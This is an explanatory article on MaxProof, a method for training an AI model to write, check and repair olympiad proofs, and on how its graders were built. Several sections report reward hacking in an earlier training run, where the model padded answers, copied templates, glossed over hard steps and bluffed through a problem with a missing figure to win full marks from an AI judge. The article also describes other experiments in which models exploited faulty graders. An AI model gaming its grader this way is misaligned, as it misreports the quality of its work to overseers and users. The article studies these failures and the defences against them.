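# MaxProof: training an AI model to write, check and repair olympiad proofs

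## What is MaxProof, and why is a written proof hard for a machine to grade?

MaxProof is a method for having a language model prove olympiad mathematics problems in ordinary prose. The model writes many proofs of one problem, looks for errors in them, repairs the more promising ones and submits a single proof. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a team from the Chinese AI company MiniMax with academic co-authors, introduced the method in *MaxProof* on 11 June 2026. They report that the company's MiniMax-M3 model used it to score 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), compared with 27 and 26 when the model wrote just one proof for each problem.

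Much of the method concerns grading. Training a model to write better proofs requires identifying which of its proofs are right, and no program that uses little compute can do that for an argument in English. MiniMax used other AI models as graders, but a model in training can learn to get high grades from them without learning any mathematics.

### MiniMax and its M3 model

MiniMax makes models for text, images, video, speech and music. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, describes the company as based in Shanghai. M3 is a general-purpose model in MiniMax's line of language models. According to *Models*, the company's list of releases, M2 came out on 27 October 2025, M3 on 1 June 2026, and a lighter successor, M3.1 Flash, on 19 October 2026. In the launch announcement, MiniMax presented M3 mainly as a model for programming and for long jobs that it carries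 out by itself with software tools.

MiniMax says on the model's download page that M3 has about 428 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Only about 23 billion are active at a time, which keeps down the cost of running the model. M3 can take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. This suits proof-writing, where a model may reason at length before it settles on an answer. In the MaxProof runs, Chen and colleagues allowed up to 256,000 tokens for each output.

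M3 also has open weights, so anyone can download its parameters and run the model on their own machines. MiniMax had promised the weights within ten days of the launch. *Day Zero* (2026), a post by the AI hosting company Modular, dates their release to 11 June, the same day as the MaxProof paper.

### How an olympiad marks a proof

Under the IMO's *Regulations*, contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and four and a half hours to solve them. Each problem is scored in whole points from 0 to 7, for a maximum total of 42. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which runs the USAMO, similarly describes it as a six-question, nine-hour proof exam spread over two days. Both contests award marks for the argument, so a correct answer without one earns little.

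The IMO puts a lot of human effort into those marks. Before the contest, a jury of national team leaders approves a marking scheme for each problem. Afterwards, a contestant's own leader and deputy assess the script, and officials called coordinators assess it independently. The two sides then meet to agree on a score. If they can't, the dispute goes to the official in charge of that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the whole jury. The process is this thorough even though the contestants are some of the best young mathematicians in the world and the markers already have solutions to the problems.

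The score needed for a gold medal changes from year to year because it depends on how the other contestants do. The jury may normally give prizes to at most half of the contestants, with first, second and third prizes in a ratio of about 1:2:3, so roughly one contestant in twelve wins gold. Chen and colleagues report that both of M3's totals are above the human gold-medal threshold.

To mark M3's work, MiniMax instead converted each proof to a standard format and had two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade it against marking schemes written by human experts. The lower of the two grades counted.

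### Rewards that a program can compute

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, and a grader gives each one a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats many thousands of times with different questions. Researchers call the model in training the policy because it chooses what to write. The policy doesn't need to see examples of good answers. Because the reward is its only feedback, training strengthens any habit that raises the reward.

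For some tasks a short program can supply that number. For a coding task, the program runs the model's code on a set of test cases and counts how many it passes. For a problem with a numerical answer, it compares the model's last line with the answer key. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a qualifying contest for the USAMO, suits this kind of checking well because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A blind guess is right about once in a thousand tries, and checking an answer takes almost no computation.

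In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA and two other institutions credit this ease of checking for much of the progress of language models on final-answer problems. They add that the reasoning behind the right answers is often flawed. This is to be expected, because a reward that depends only on the final answer does not directly reward sound reasoning.

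### Why an argument is harder to grade

Problem 5 of the 2010 IMO shows that a final answer can be worth little without a proof. Six boxes stand in a row, each holding one coin. Two kinds of move are allowed. The first removes a coin from a box and adds two to the next box. The second removes a coin from one of the first four boxes and swaps the contents of the next two boxes. Can a series of these moves leave the first five boxes empty and exactly 2010^(2010^2010) coins in the sixth?

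The answer is yes, and *IMO 2010 #5* (Wolstenholme, 2014) gives a solution. A guess would be right half the time, so the mathematics lies in showing how to reach the target. If a box holds *a* coins and the next two are empty, a combination of the two moves turns the *a* coins into 2^*a* coins in the next box. With one more empty box, repeating this produces a tower of *a* twos (2, then 2^2 = 4, then 2^4 = 16, and so on). A few opening moves put three coins in the second box and empty the rest. The tower method turns these into 16 coins in the third box, and then into a tower of sixteen twos in the fourth, which is far more than the target. Each swap of the two empty boxes at the end removes one coin from the fourth box, and this is repeated until exactly a quarter of the target is left. Doubling that number twice gives the target.

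Chen and colleagues quote parts of an attempt at this problem from an earlier MiniMax training run. The model answered "Yes". It defined a weighted total of the coins and asserted that the moves could change this total to any whole number. It then looked for an obstacle in the arithmetic of remainders, found none, and concluded that the target could be reached. It never showed how to reach the target, but the AI grader used in that run gave the attempt full marks.

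The team had a second AI model, here called the independent judge, grade the same attempt, and it gave 0.05 out of 1. It correctly objected that the central claim had no proof and that failing to find an obstacle does not prove that a construction exists. But it also wrongly gave the answer as "No", relying on a supposed invariant (a quantity that no move can change) that requires 2^5 to leave a remainder of −1 on division by 2011. The remainder is actually 32. Chen and colleagues repeat this wrong answer in their commentary. So one AI grader accepted a worthless proof, and another rejected it partly for a bad reason, even though the problem's solution had been public for years.

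A *verifier* is an AI system that reads a written proof and returns a critique along with a score or verdict. A *generative* verifier also writes out its reasoning. A verifier may combine the scores of several *judges*, which are separate models or the same model under different instructions. Judges often work from a *rubric*, a marking scheme derived from a reference solution. For the coin problem, a rubric might give some points for the doubling trick, more for the towers, and the rest for hitting the target exactly. According to *MaxProof*, MiniMax's shorter account of the project, the rubrics used in training were written partly by a model that imitated examples by human annotators.

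A *false positive* is a wrong proof that the verifier grades as correct, like the attempt above, and a *false negative* is a correct proof that it grades as wrong. For example, a judge might reject a correct solution of the coin problem because its approach isn't in the rubric.

Judges face this second danger all the time, because most problems have many valid proofs and a grader cannot just compare a proof with the reference. Every readable proof also leaves out routine steps, and a phrase such as "it can be shown" may cover two lines of algebra or the whole difficulty of the problem. The judge has to do some of the mathematics to tell which. A capable judge may then fill in a missing step without noticing that the proof left it out, which MiniMax calls ghostwriting. The company had to instruct its verifier to separate what the candidate wrote from what the verifier had worked out, and counts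 this among the changes that brought the largest gains in practice.

A solution's style can also mislead a machine grader. The NVIDIA-led team found that a judge's performance depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. Reinforcement learning made judges less sensitive to the wording and better at grading proofs, but no more precise at identifying solutions with a correct final answer. The team thinks this suggests that current models often give more weight to whether a solution looks correct, or to its procedure, than to whether it is valid.

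Once such a judge supplies the reward for training, its weaknesses become something to exploit. *Reward hacking* means raising the training score by way of the grader's flaws, without getting better at the task. A model that writes code can do it by printing the outputs that the tests expect. A model that writes proofs can do it by adding confident headings and a section labelled "Verification", if its judge takes these for signs of care. MiniMax's earlier proof training, during the development of the M2 models, ended this way. (A proof in a formal language such as Lean avoids much of the difficulty, because software can check each step. MaxProof works with proofs in ordinary language.)

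### The system in outline

MiniMax trained M3 to write proofs from scratch, find errors in proofs, and repair flawed ones. It first trained a model for each skill, which Chen and colleagues call the Proof Expert, the Verifier Expert and the Fixer Expert. The Proof Expert was trained by reinforcement learning, with outside AI models as graders because MiniMax's own models were not yet good enough at checking proofs to provide a reliable reward. The graders produced a list of errors and a verdict for each attempt, which became training data for the other two models. The Verifier Expert learned to write the same kind of critique as the graders. The Fixer Expert learned from examples in which a flawed proof and its critique led to a corrected proof that the graders accepted. MiniMax then merged all three skills into the single released M3, which uses the skill that the prompt's instructions call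 for.

The second half of the system runs when M3 is given a new problem, and it does not change the model. It relies on the fact that a model's best attempt is often much better than its typical one. Suppose M3 writes four proofs of a problem that deserve 2, 7, 0 and 3 points. A *one-shot* system, which writes one proof and submits it, would earn 3 points here on average. The best score among the four, called *best@4* (or *best@K* for K attempts), is 7. But a contestant hands in only one proof per problem, so the score that counts is *pass@1*, the score of the attempt the system actually submits. A system that cannot tell its good proof from its bad ones gains nothing by writing several. MiniMax says MaxProof is meant to turn best@K into a more stable pass@1.

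The search begins with 32 independent proofs. M3, acting as the verifier, grades each proof four times, and only the lowest grade counts. In each round, the system picks four strong and reasonably different candidates and has M3 write two new versions of each, one that fixes the listed errors and one that tries a different approach. The new versions are graded the same way and join the pool. The search stops after ten rounds, or earlier if two proofs in the pool have full marks. The system requires two because a single perfect grade may be a false positive. M3 then compares the leading candidates in pairs, in a small knockout tournament, and the system submits the winner.

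## How did an earlier model learn to fool its grader?

MiniMax designed the M3 system after an earlier attempt failed. While developing the M2 models, the company had tried reinforcement learning on proofs, with a single AI judge that marked each proof against a rubric. The scores rose, and at first the run looked like a success. When Chen and colleagues examined it more closely, they concluded that the model had learned to write in a way that earned high scores from the judge, but its mathematics had not really improved.

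The team did have a private set of test problems, but the judge that graded the training proofs graded these too. Fresh problems can show whether a model has merely memorised the old ones. They can't show whether it has learned to exploit the judge, because a trick that works on the judge works on new problems as well. Chen and colleagues draw the lesson that a benchmark score cannot by itself tell a real gain from a hacked one. (They describe the same curve in one place as the rising test score and in another as the false-positive rate, so it is unclear which of the two the published chart shows.)

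### Four habits that raised the score

Suppose a model makes several attempts at a problem that it can't solve. One attempt stops halfway and admits that a step is missing. Another has the same gap but covers it with "it can be shown that" and continues to a tidy conclusion. If the judge gives the second attempt a higher score, training makes attempts like it more common, even if each adjustment is small. Chen and colleagues describe the hacking as a slow drift in the model's writing with no particular starting point, and they sort what they saw into four patterns.

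First, the model's answers got longer. The visible part of a typical answer grew from about 3,500 characters to 10,000, and the hidden reasoning before it grew as well. A long proof is more likely to contain the keywords in a rubric, and a judge has more trouble finding its weak spot.

The second is a fixed format. The model came to divide its answers into numbered steps, with a section headed "Verification" and a block for the final answer. By the end of the run, 70–80% of its answers followed this template. Chen and colleagues also give the figure as more than 80%, and say the model used the template even where it made no mathematical sense. The opening words changed even more. The share of answers beginning with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%, while the share beginning with "To prove" or "To solve" fell from about 80% to 10%.

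The new opening is the hardest of these changes to explain as better mathematics. A longer proof may be more complete, and numbered steps can help a reader, but the words "We are given" cannot make an argument sounder. Either the judge slightly preferred those words, or they happened to occur in proofs that scored well for other reasons and training reinforced them too.

In the third pattern, which does more damage to the mathematics, the model began to write phrases such as "after simplification" in place of the difficult part of the argument. The surrounding text was often correct and contained the words the rubric required, so a single judge rarely objected.

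The last pattern is a catch-all for the judge's biases, such as phrasings it rewarded and errors it tended not to penalize. It overlaps with the other three, since giving extra marks for length is also a bias. Chen and colleagues consider it the most harmful of the four because the score can rise a lot while the quality of the proofs stays the same or falls.

### Nine warning signs

After the run, the team collected the symptoms into a monitoring dashboard for later training. According to Chen and colleagues, it tracks nine signals:

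- the gap between scores on training problems and on test problems
- an abnormal split of the scores into two clusters
- changes in the length of the visible proof and of the hidden reasoning
- the difference in score between proof problems and other problems
- the spread of structural templates
- the spread of stock openings
- how often the model interrupts its hidden reasoning with "Wait" or something similar to correct itself
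- how often it uses phrases that gloss over a step
- an overall hacking score that combines the signals

Most of these signals take little compute, and several need only a count of characters or phrases. Any one of them can change for reasons unrelated to hacking. For example, a model that tackles harder problems will probably write longer proofs. The team therefore wants to read the signals together. But it chose them after seeing the M2 run, so that run can't show how early the dashboard would detect a new kind of hacking.

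### Grading the proofs a second time

Because changes in style do not prove that the mathematics is bad, the team had the independent judge grade proofs from the run and compared its scores with the training scores. The team counted a proof as a false positive if its training score was at least 0.7 and its independent score at most 0.3. Chen and colleagues report that the share of false positives rose from about 2.9% to 8.0% during training.

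Chen and colleagues also looked at 30 proofs with perfect training scores from late in the run, between training steps 200 and 250. The independent judge rated 5 of them correct (17%), 15 partly correct (50%) and 10 incorrect (33%). They report mean scores of 0.55 from the independent judge and 0.99 from the training judge.

The 8% is a share of all the proofs compared, including the many that the training judge may have marked down, while the 33% is a share of only the proofs with perfect scores. If 24 of every 100 proofs got high marks and 8 of those were bad, the false-positive rate by MiniMax's definition would be 8%, but a third of the highly marked proofs would be bad. The 33% matters more for training, because the model learns to imitate highly marked proofs.

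The definition also excludes proofs that got full marks in training but 0.5 from the independent judge, although half of the 30 proofs were only partly correct. The rate may have risen from 2.9% to 8.0% because the training judge became easier to fool, or simply because the model earned more high scores, both deserved and undeserved. The percentages alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

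Thirty proofs is also a small sample. Even if the team drew them at random, anywhere from a fifth to a half of all the proofs with perfect scores could plausibly be incorrect.

Chen and colleagues print extracts from four of the proofs, one for each pattern. All four had a perfect score in training, but the independent judge gave them 0.05 or 0.1. The original problems and their solutions are mostly public, so readers can check both the proofs and the judge.

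### The coin problem again

Chen and colleagues illustrate length with the model's attempt at Problem 5 of the 2010 IMO, which involves six boxes of coins. This is an odd choice because the visible answer has only 5,255 characters, about half of what became typical. The hidden reasoning is more than twenty times as long. They think this fits a model that spends its effort on appearances, but it would equally fit a model that worked for a long time on a problem it couldn't solve.

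The attempt relies on a weighted total in which a coin counts 32 in the first box, 16 in the second, and so on down to 1 in the sixth. The first kind of move replaces one coin with two of half the value, so the total stays the same, but the second kind, the swap, can change it. The total starts at 63 and has to reach 2010^(2010^2010).

To support its claim that the moves could take the total to any large number, the model gave a correct example that raises it from 63 to 64. The example starts with 1, 18 and 23 coins in the last three boxes and none in the others. The model never showed how to reach this position, though the first kind of move is enough to get there. The second kind of move then uses up the single coin in the fourth box and swaps the 18 with the 23, which brings the total to 64. This leaves the first four boxes empty, and the second kind of move needs a coin from one of them,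 so the total can never change again. The hard part of the problem is building an enormous number before those coins run out, which the attempt doesn't address.

The model correctly calculated the remainders on division by 4, 7 and 31. They don't help it reach the target, but they fill the answer with arithmetic that a judge can approve.

Zantema (2011), who proposed the problem, explains in *A problem from IMO 2010* that the original version told contestants the target could be reached and asked them to prove it. The model's correct "Yes" would have earned no points in that version.

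The independent judge's argument for "No" has a worse flaw than the false remainder of 2^5. The judge weighted the boxes in the opposite order, from 1 for the first to 32 for the sixth, and asserted that no move changes the weighted total's remainder on division by 2011. But one possible first move, taking the coin out of the first box and adding two to the second, changes the total from 63 to 66.

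Chen and colleagues report that both judges had the same reference solution and rubric. One accepted "Yes", while the other required "No". If the reference solution gave an answer, one judge must have contradicted it.

### Unlucky numbers

The example of skipped steps comes from the 2010 All-Russian Olympiad. A positive whole number *n* is "unlucky" if it can't be written as (*x*² − 1)/(*y*² − 1), where *x* and *y* are whole numbers greater than 1. Chen and colleagues shorten the question to "determine all unlucky numbers". In the English version in the Art of Problem Solving website's archive (*2010 All-Russian Olympiad*, 2019), the question is only whether there are finitely or infinitely many.

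The model correctly answered "infinitely many", but in its argument it claimed that the unlucky numbers are 4 and all the odd squares from 9 upwards. That is false, because 225 is an odd square and (26² − 1)/(2² − 1) = 675/3 = 225.

The error begins where the model asserted that, for an odd square *n* = *m*², *x* must be one more or one less than a multiple of *m*. This holds when *m* is an odd prime but can fail otherwise. For *n* = 225, *m* is 15 and *x* is 26, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 15. The model then wrote that "plugging into the equation and simplifying leads to contradictions", but it didn't show any contradictions.

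A correct proof needs only the primes, and the missing part is short. In the official booklet of problems and solutions, *Материалы для проведения заключительного этапа XXXVI Всероссийской математической олимпиады школьников*, Агаханов, Белов-Канель and colleagues (2010) prove that the square of every odd prime *p* is unlucky. Suppose that *p*²(*y*² − 1) = *x*² − 1. Then *p* divides either *x* + 1 or *x* − 1, but not both, since they differ by 2. If *p* divides *x* + 1, then so does *p*², and *x* = *kp*² − 1 for some positive whole number *k*. Substituting this gives *y*² = *k*²*p*² − 2*k* + 1. That number lies strictly between the consecutive squares (*kp* − 1)² and (*kp*)², so it cannot be a square. The other case works the same way. Since there are infinitely many odd primes, there are infinitely many unlucky numbers.

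The model had the right answer and a usable first step, but it wrote "leads to contradictions" instead of working through this algebra. A mark of 0.1 is about right for such a proof.

The judge's reasons for the mark are less convincing. Its decisive objection was that 9 = (5² − 1)/(2² − 1), but the right-hand side is 24/3, which is 8. According to the official proof, 9 is unlucky, as the model said. Chen and colleagues repeat the mistake in their commentary, writing that a judge who looked for 9 in the model's set would reject the answer at once.

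The judge also faulted the model for not proving its claim that every number that is not a square can be written in the required form. The criticism is fair, but the claim is true, and the method the model named does prove it. For any *n* that is not a square, there are positive whole numbers *u* and *v* with *u*² − *nv*² = 1, and then *x* = *u* + *nv* and *y* = *u* + *v* satisfy (*x*² − 1)/(*y*² − 1) = *n*. For *n* = 2 this gives (7² − 1)/(5² − 1) = 48/24 = 2. The model omitted one line of routine algebra, in a part of the argument that the original question doesn't need.

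### A game on a grid

The fourth problem of the 2019 Balkan Mathematical Olympiad is a game between Anna and Bob on a square grid whose coordinates run from −2019 to 2019, with the four corners removed. Anna's token starts in the centre. Bob goes first, and on each turn he deletes up to two points on each side of the boundary. Anna then moves the token exactly three steps. She wins if it lands on a boundary point that Bob has not deleted. Does she have a winning strategy?

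The model's boxed "No" is right for the question as the contest set it, though it looks wrong in the extracts, where A is the player who deletes points. The problem is very hard. All six British contestants scored 0 out of 10 on it, according to the UK team leader's report, *Balkan Mathematical Olympiad 2019* (Rowland, 2019).

The model argued by counting that Bob can always block Anna. When she comes close to a side, she threatens at most seven points on it, and by then Bob has had more than 670 turns and could have deleted over 1,300 points on that side. The independent judge correctly objected that Bob must have deleted the right points, and Anna chooses where to go after seeing which ones he has deleted.

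In Rowland's solution, Bob uses his early turns to delete every third point along each side. Later, when he must remove three neighbouring points ahead of Anna, one is already gone, so his two deletions are enough. The rest of the solution deals with the positions from which she threatens five points. The solution depends on 2019 being a multiple of 3, because Anna moves three steps at a time, and Rowland remarks that she can win on any grid whose size is not a multiple of 3. The model's count doesn't use this fact, so it would apply almost unchanged to a grid that runs to 2020, where the conclusion is false.

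The proof also contradicts itself. In a closing "Final Check", the model wrote that Bob will have deleted the whole boundary by his 2019th turn, while the token is "still far from the boundary". But Anna needs only 673 turns to reach the boundary, a figure the model had relied on a few lines earlier. The summary of the independent judge's verdict doesn't mention the contradiction.

Chen and colleagues use this proof as an example of the judge's biases. They suggest that the model's confident tone influenced the training judge on a problem that the judge couldn't quickly solve, but concede that one proof is weak evidence of a pattern. A direct test would be to reword the proof without changing the mathematics and check whether the score changes.

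### A tile without a picture

The remaining problem, the example for fixed format, is to decide whether copies of a tile made of four unit squares can be laid on a rectangular floor so that every unit square is covered by the same number of tiles. The floor is 2004 by 2006 in the first part and 2005 by 2006 in the second. The tile's shape is "the one shown in the figure", but the model had no figure.

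The model detected that the tile's shape was missing and tried to infer it from what a problem-setter would probably want. It reasoned that a two-part question should have a different answer for each part, so the tile must make the answers differ. It chose the two-by-two square, for which the answers are yes and no, and presented this in numbered steps with a boxed conclusion.

This fails even as a process of elimination. The model had ruled out the straight tile, four squares in a row, by wrongly claiming that it can cover any floor evenly. If the floor is coloured diagonally in four repeating colours, a straight tile always covers one square of each. On the 2005 by 2006 floor, two of the colours occur once more than the other two, so an even covering is impossible. On the 2004 by 2006 floor, an even covering is easy because 2004 is a multiple of 4. The straight tile therefore gives the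 same pair of answers as the square tile.

The original is probably a Vietnamese problem about placing marbles on a board, four at a time. AoPS's *2006 Vietnam National Olympiad* (2020) lists it with the same two board sizes. The problem allows four arrangements, each shown in a picture, and at most one of them can be the two-by-two square.

Here the independent judge was right on the main point, that an argument about the wrong tile is irrelevant. The problem could not be solved as given, and the honest response was to say so. The training judge instead gave full marks to a confident guess, which is worse than an ordinary false positive because it teaches a model to bluff.

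### What the second judge's mistakes do to the numbers

All four proofs deserved low marks, for reasons anyone can check. The model gave the correct final answer to the three solvable problems, but each of these has only two possible answers, and each proof left out the part that makes the problem hard.

The rates are less certain. In two of the four examples, the independent judge based its verdict partly on a false mathematical claim, and both times the team that published the example repeated the claim. The judge's marks were still about right because the proofs had other faults. On a correct proof, the same kind of mistake could turn a pass into a fail and add to the count of false positives. A judge can also overlook a gap, as this one seems to have overlooked the contradiction in the grid game, which makes the count too low. Four examples picked as illustrations can't show which error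 is more common among the 30 proofs, let alone in the whole run. A mathematician's marks for those 30 would be much better evidence.

The rise in the false-positive rate may be more reliable than the rate itself, because mistakes made by the independent judge at a constant rate would not on their own produce an upward trend. But the proofs from late in the run were almost three times as long as the early ones and had a different format, and both differences may have affected the judge's accuracy. The figures for length, template and opening words avoid this problem, since a program can count them without deciding whether a proof is correct.

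## How does the redesigned grader turn a proof into a training reward?

The M2 run relied on a single judge with a rubric, and the model learned to write whatever that judge marked highly. For M3, MiniMax put each proof through four layers of checks before giving it a reward. Chen and colleagues made suppressing false positives their top priority, ahead of average accuracy, even if the grader then rejected more correct proofs. In their experience, a verifier can look accurate on a fixed set of proofs and still ruin a training run, because training amplifies its mistakes.

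### Four layers of checks

The first layer is ordinary software that applies coded rules to catch obviously abnormal output, such as an excessively long solution or raw reasoning that the model never organised into a proof. It gives such output zero, and no judge reads it. Chen and colleagues credit this layer with blocking two habits from the M2 run, the growing length and the fixed template, but it can probably do so only in extreme cases. The M2 model's worthless attempt at the coin problem was fairly short, so a length limit strict enough to catch it would also reject many good proofs, and so would a rule against numbered steps.

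In the second layer, which targets phrasings that a judge happens to like, an AI model rewrites each remaining proof in a standard format. The judges then see much the same layout and style every time, so an opening such as "We are given" should earn nothing. This layer seems better suited than the first to handling the template.

Rewording an answer can expose an inflated score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment that trained a model against a grader of individual reasoning steps. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's answers, 43% of its gain in reward vanished. But the rewriting model must not change the mathematics. If it replaces "after simplification" with a correct calculation, the judges will grade a better proof than the policy wrote.

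Three judges then grade the rewritten proof in parallel. They run on two outside frontier models, which were among the most capable available at the time. Two judges use a rubric, and the third looks for errors without one. A rubric gives a judge a definite standard, but a weak proof can mention the items on it without proving them. Chen and colleagues intend the three judges to catch skipped steps, reasoning that one judge usually checks places that another does not. Using two models also makes it harder for the policy to adapt to the grading habits of one.

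Grading one proof takes from a few seconds to tens of seconds, including retries when a judge is slow or fails to respond. Chen and colleagues say the checks noticeably slow training.

The fourth layer sets the reward to the lowest of the three judges' scores, the pessimistic minimum. If the judges give a proof 7, 7 and 1, the reward is 1, although the average is 5. A trick therefore gets a high reward only if it fools all three judges. This layer is meant to limit the false positives that get past the other three layers, rather than to target any one M2 habit.

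Earlier work applied a similar idea to reward models, which are networks that learn to predict human preferences. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested conservative ways of combining the scores of several reward models, including taking the lowest, and used a much larger reward model as the measure of true quality. When the system picked the highest-scoring of several answers, conservative scoring almost eliminated the tendency to choose answers that the smaller models overrated. In reinforcement learning, it always reduced the problem.

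### What the minimum does to the error rates

Suppose each judge either passes or fails a proof, and passes 20% of wrong proofs and 90% of right ones. If the judges' errors are independent, all three pass a wrong proof 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time and a right proof 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time. Compared with a single judge, the false-positive rate falls from 20% to 0.8%, while the false-negative rate rises from 10% to about 27%.

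This trade-off is worthwhile on a hard problem. Suppose only 10 of the policy's 100 attempts are correct. A single judge passes 9 of the correct proofs and 18 of the wrong ones, so two-thirds of the proofs it passes are wrong. If all three judges must pass a proof, about 7 correct proofs and fewer than 1 wrong one get through.

Real judges may catch far fewer errors than this. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured how well a language model checks its own answers on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. The model was almost always right when it rejected an answer, but it rejected only 9–13% of the wrong answers. Three independent judges that weak would still pass 66–75% of wrong proofs. MiniMax's judges should do better, since they are stronger models and two of them have a rubric. But their errors are unlikely to be fully independent,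 so together they probably catch fewer wrong proofs than multiplying their error rates suggests.

### Comparing attempts at the same problem

A score of 3 may be poor on an easy problem and excellent on a hard one. The training algorithm therefore has the policy write a group of proofs of the same problem and compares each reward with the others:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here R_i is the reward of proof number *i*, mean(R) is the average of the rewards in the group, and std(R) is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around that average. A_i is the proof's *advantage*. Training makes the model more likely to write proofs with a positive advantage and less likely to write proofs with a negative one. The formula comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models.

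Suppose four proofs earn 0, 0, 2 and 7 points. The average score is 2.25 and the standard deviation is about 2.86, so the best proof has an advantage of (7 − 2.25)/2.86, or about 1.66. The proof with 2 points gets −0.09, and the two with 0 points get −0.79 each.

Chen and colleagues score proofs from 0 to 7 in the paper and from 0 to 1 in the company's blog post. The choice of scale doesn't affect the advantages, because they are divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 7 also multiplies the standard deviation by 7, and the two factors cancel.

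The reward applies to the proof as a whole, so every token in it gets the same advantage. Training therefore discourages a sound lemma in a failed proof along with the mistake that made the proof fail. MiniMax accepted this to avoid adding a separate system for grading each step.

### Why a false positive costs more than a false negative

Suppose all four attempts at a hard problem are wrong, but the judges give 7 to one that looks convincing and 0 to the rest. That attempt gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a correct proof would have earned in its place, so this false positive trains the model to bluff. If the fourth attempt is instead correct and the judges wrongly give it 0, all four rewards are equal. The policy then learns nothing from the group, so the false negative only wastes some computation.

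A false negative does more harm on an easy problem. If three correct proofs get 7 and a fourth correct proof gets 0, the fourth has an advantage of −1.73, and training discourages a good argument. But a model that learns to avoid wrongful rejections still has to solve the problem to earn a reward, while one that learns to trigger wrongful approvals can earn a reward without solving it.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this difference by planting faults in a grader. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can compute the true answer. One faulty grader rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. One model learned to answer in Chinese and the other found a way to confuse the language detector. Their arithmetic then improved, so the fault had only delayed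 their learning.

Gupta and Joshi describe another faulty grader, which accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model started writing Python-like code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader. When the grader instead accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly correct reasoning but stopped improving too soon, at 64.3%. This second case resembles the M2 model's use of "We are given".

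A low false-positive rate at the start did not prevent the damage. In one test, the grader accepted answers close to the true value. Egashira and colleagues then restricted it to near misses on one side of that value. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models did worse, apparently because the reward now pushed all their errors in one direction. MiniMax's low-false-positive principle is therefore incomplete, because a rare grader mistake can matter more than a common one if the policy can learn to trigger it on demand.

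Purely random mistakes are less dangerous. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues analyse a grader whose errors depend only on whether an answer is right. They define J as the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. Their theory predicts that the model will still learn if J is above zero, though usually more slowly than with a perfect grader.

The pessimistic minimum hardly changes J. In the worked example, J is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.70 with one judge and 0.729 − 0.008 = 0.721 with three. The minimum has a larger effect on the average difference in advantage between a right and a wrong proof, which is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. When one attempt in ten is right, this difference rises from about 1.6 with one judge to 2.7 with three. When nine in ten are right, it falls from about 1.9 to 1.5. Under this theory, the stricter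 rule gives a clearer signal on hard problems and a weaker one on easy problems.

Experiments with programming tasks also suggest that random mistakes are often tolerable. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reversed all the test results for randomly chosen groups of answers. Reversing 20% of the groups lowered performance by less than one percentage point on average, although the uncertainty was larger than the drop. In expectation, the unreversed groups outweigh the reversed ones because there are more of them. The team also tried unequal rates of false positives and false negatives, but cautions that this experiment can't show that avoiding false positives is generally preferable.

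Their results with AI judges varied much more. Peak scores were 0.900 with real software tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each judge had only one training run, and the judges differed in both how often they erred and the kinds of errors they made. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat an AI judge's mistakes as harmless random noise.

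### Groups with nearly equal scores

If four proofs earn 3, 3, 3 and 4 points, the average is 3.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so the best proof has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73. The 7-point proof in the earlier group had a smaller advantage, 1.66. In a group scoring 0, 0, 0 and 7, the best proof would have exactly the same advantage as the 4-point proof here.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that, in general, when one reward in a group is higher than the others and the others are all equal, the size of the gap has no effect on the advantages. A judge that graded the same four proofs again might easily give the last one 3 points, or give one of the others 4. In that case, the algorithm would have treated a chance difference in grading as strong evidence about which proof to imitate.

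MiniMax's graded scores make such cases more likely. If a proof could only pass or fail, any group of four proofs with differing scores would have a standard deviation of at least 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. The graded scores 3, 3, 3 and 4, converted to that scale, have a standard deviation of only 0.06. But graded scores also let the model learn from a group in which every proof is incomplete and some make more progress than others.

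The smaller the true differences, the noisier the training becomes. *RAGEN-2* (2026) contains a proof that dividing by the standard deviation sets a minimum level of noise in the update, and that this minimum doubles when the variance of the rewards halves. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation.)

To remedy this, MiniMax drops a whole group when the standard deviation of its scores is below a threshold. With a threshold of 1 point, for example, it would drop a group with scores of 3, 3, 3 and 4 but keep one with scores of 0, 0, 2 and 7.

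Other methods handle the spread differently. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO divides by the standard deviation, while its variant Dr. GRPO does not. DAPO, another variant, drops only groups whose rewards are all the same. MiniMax's filter extends that rule to groups whose rewards are almost the same. *Uniworld-V2* (2025) had already used a similar filter to train an image-editing model, but it dropped a group only if its average reward was also high.

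Leaving out the division may be the simpler fix. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this improved results when rewards were finely graded and noisy, but had little effect when they were sparse and noise-free. Without the division, the 4-point proof above would have an advantage of 0.75 and the 7-point proof 4.75, which better reflects the difference between them.

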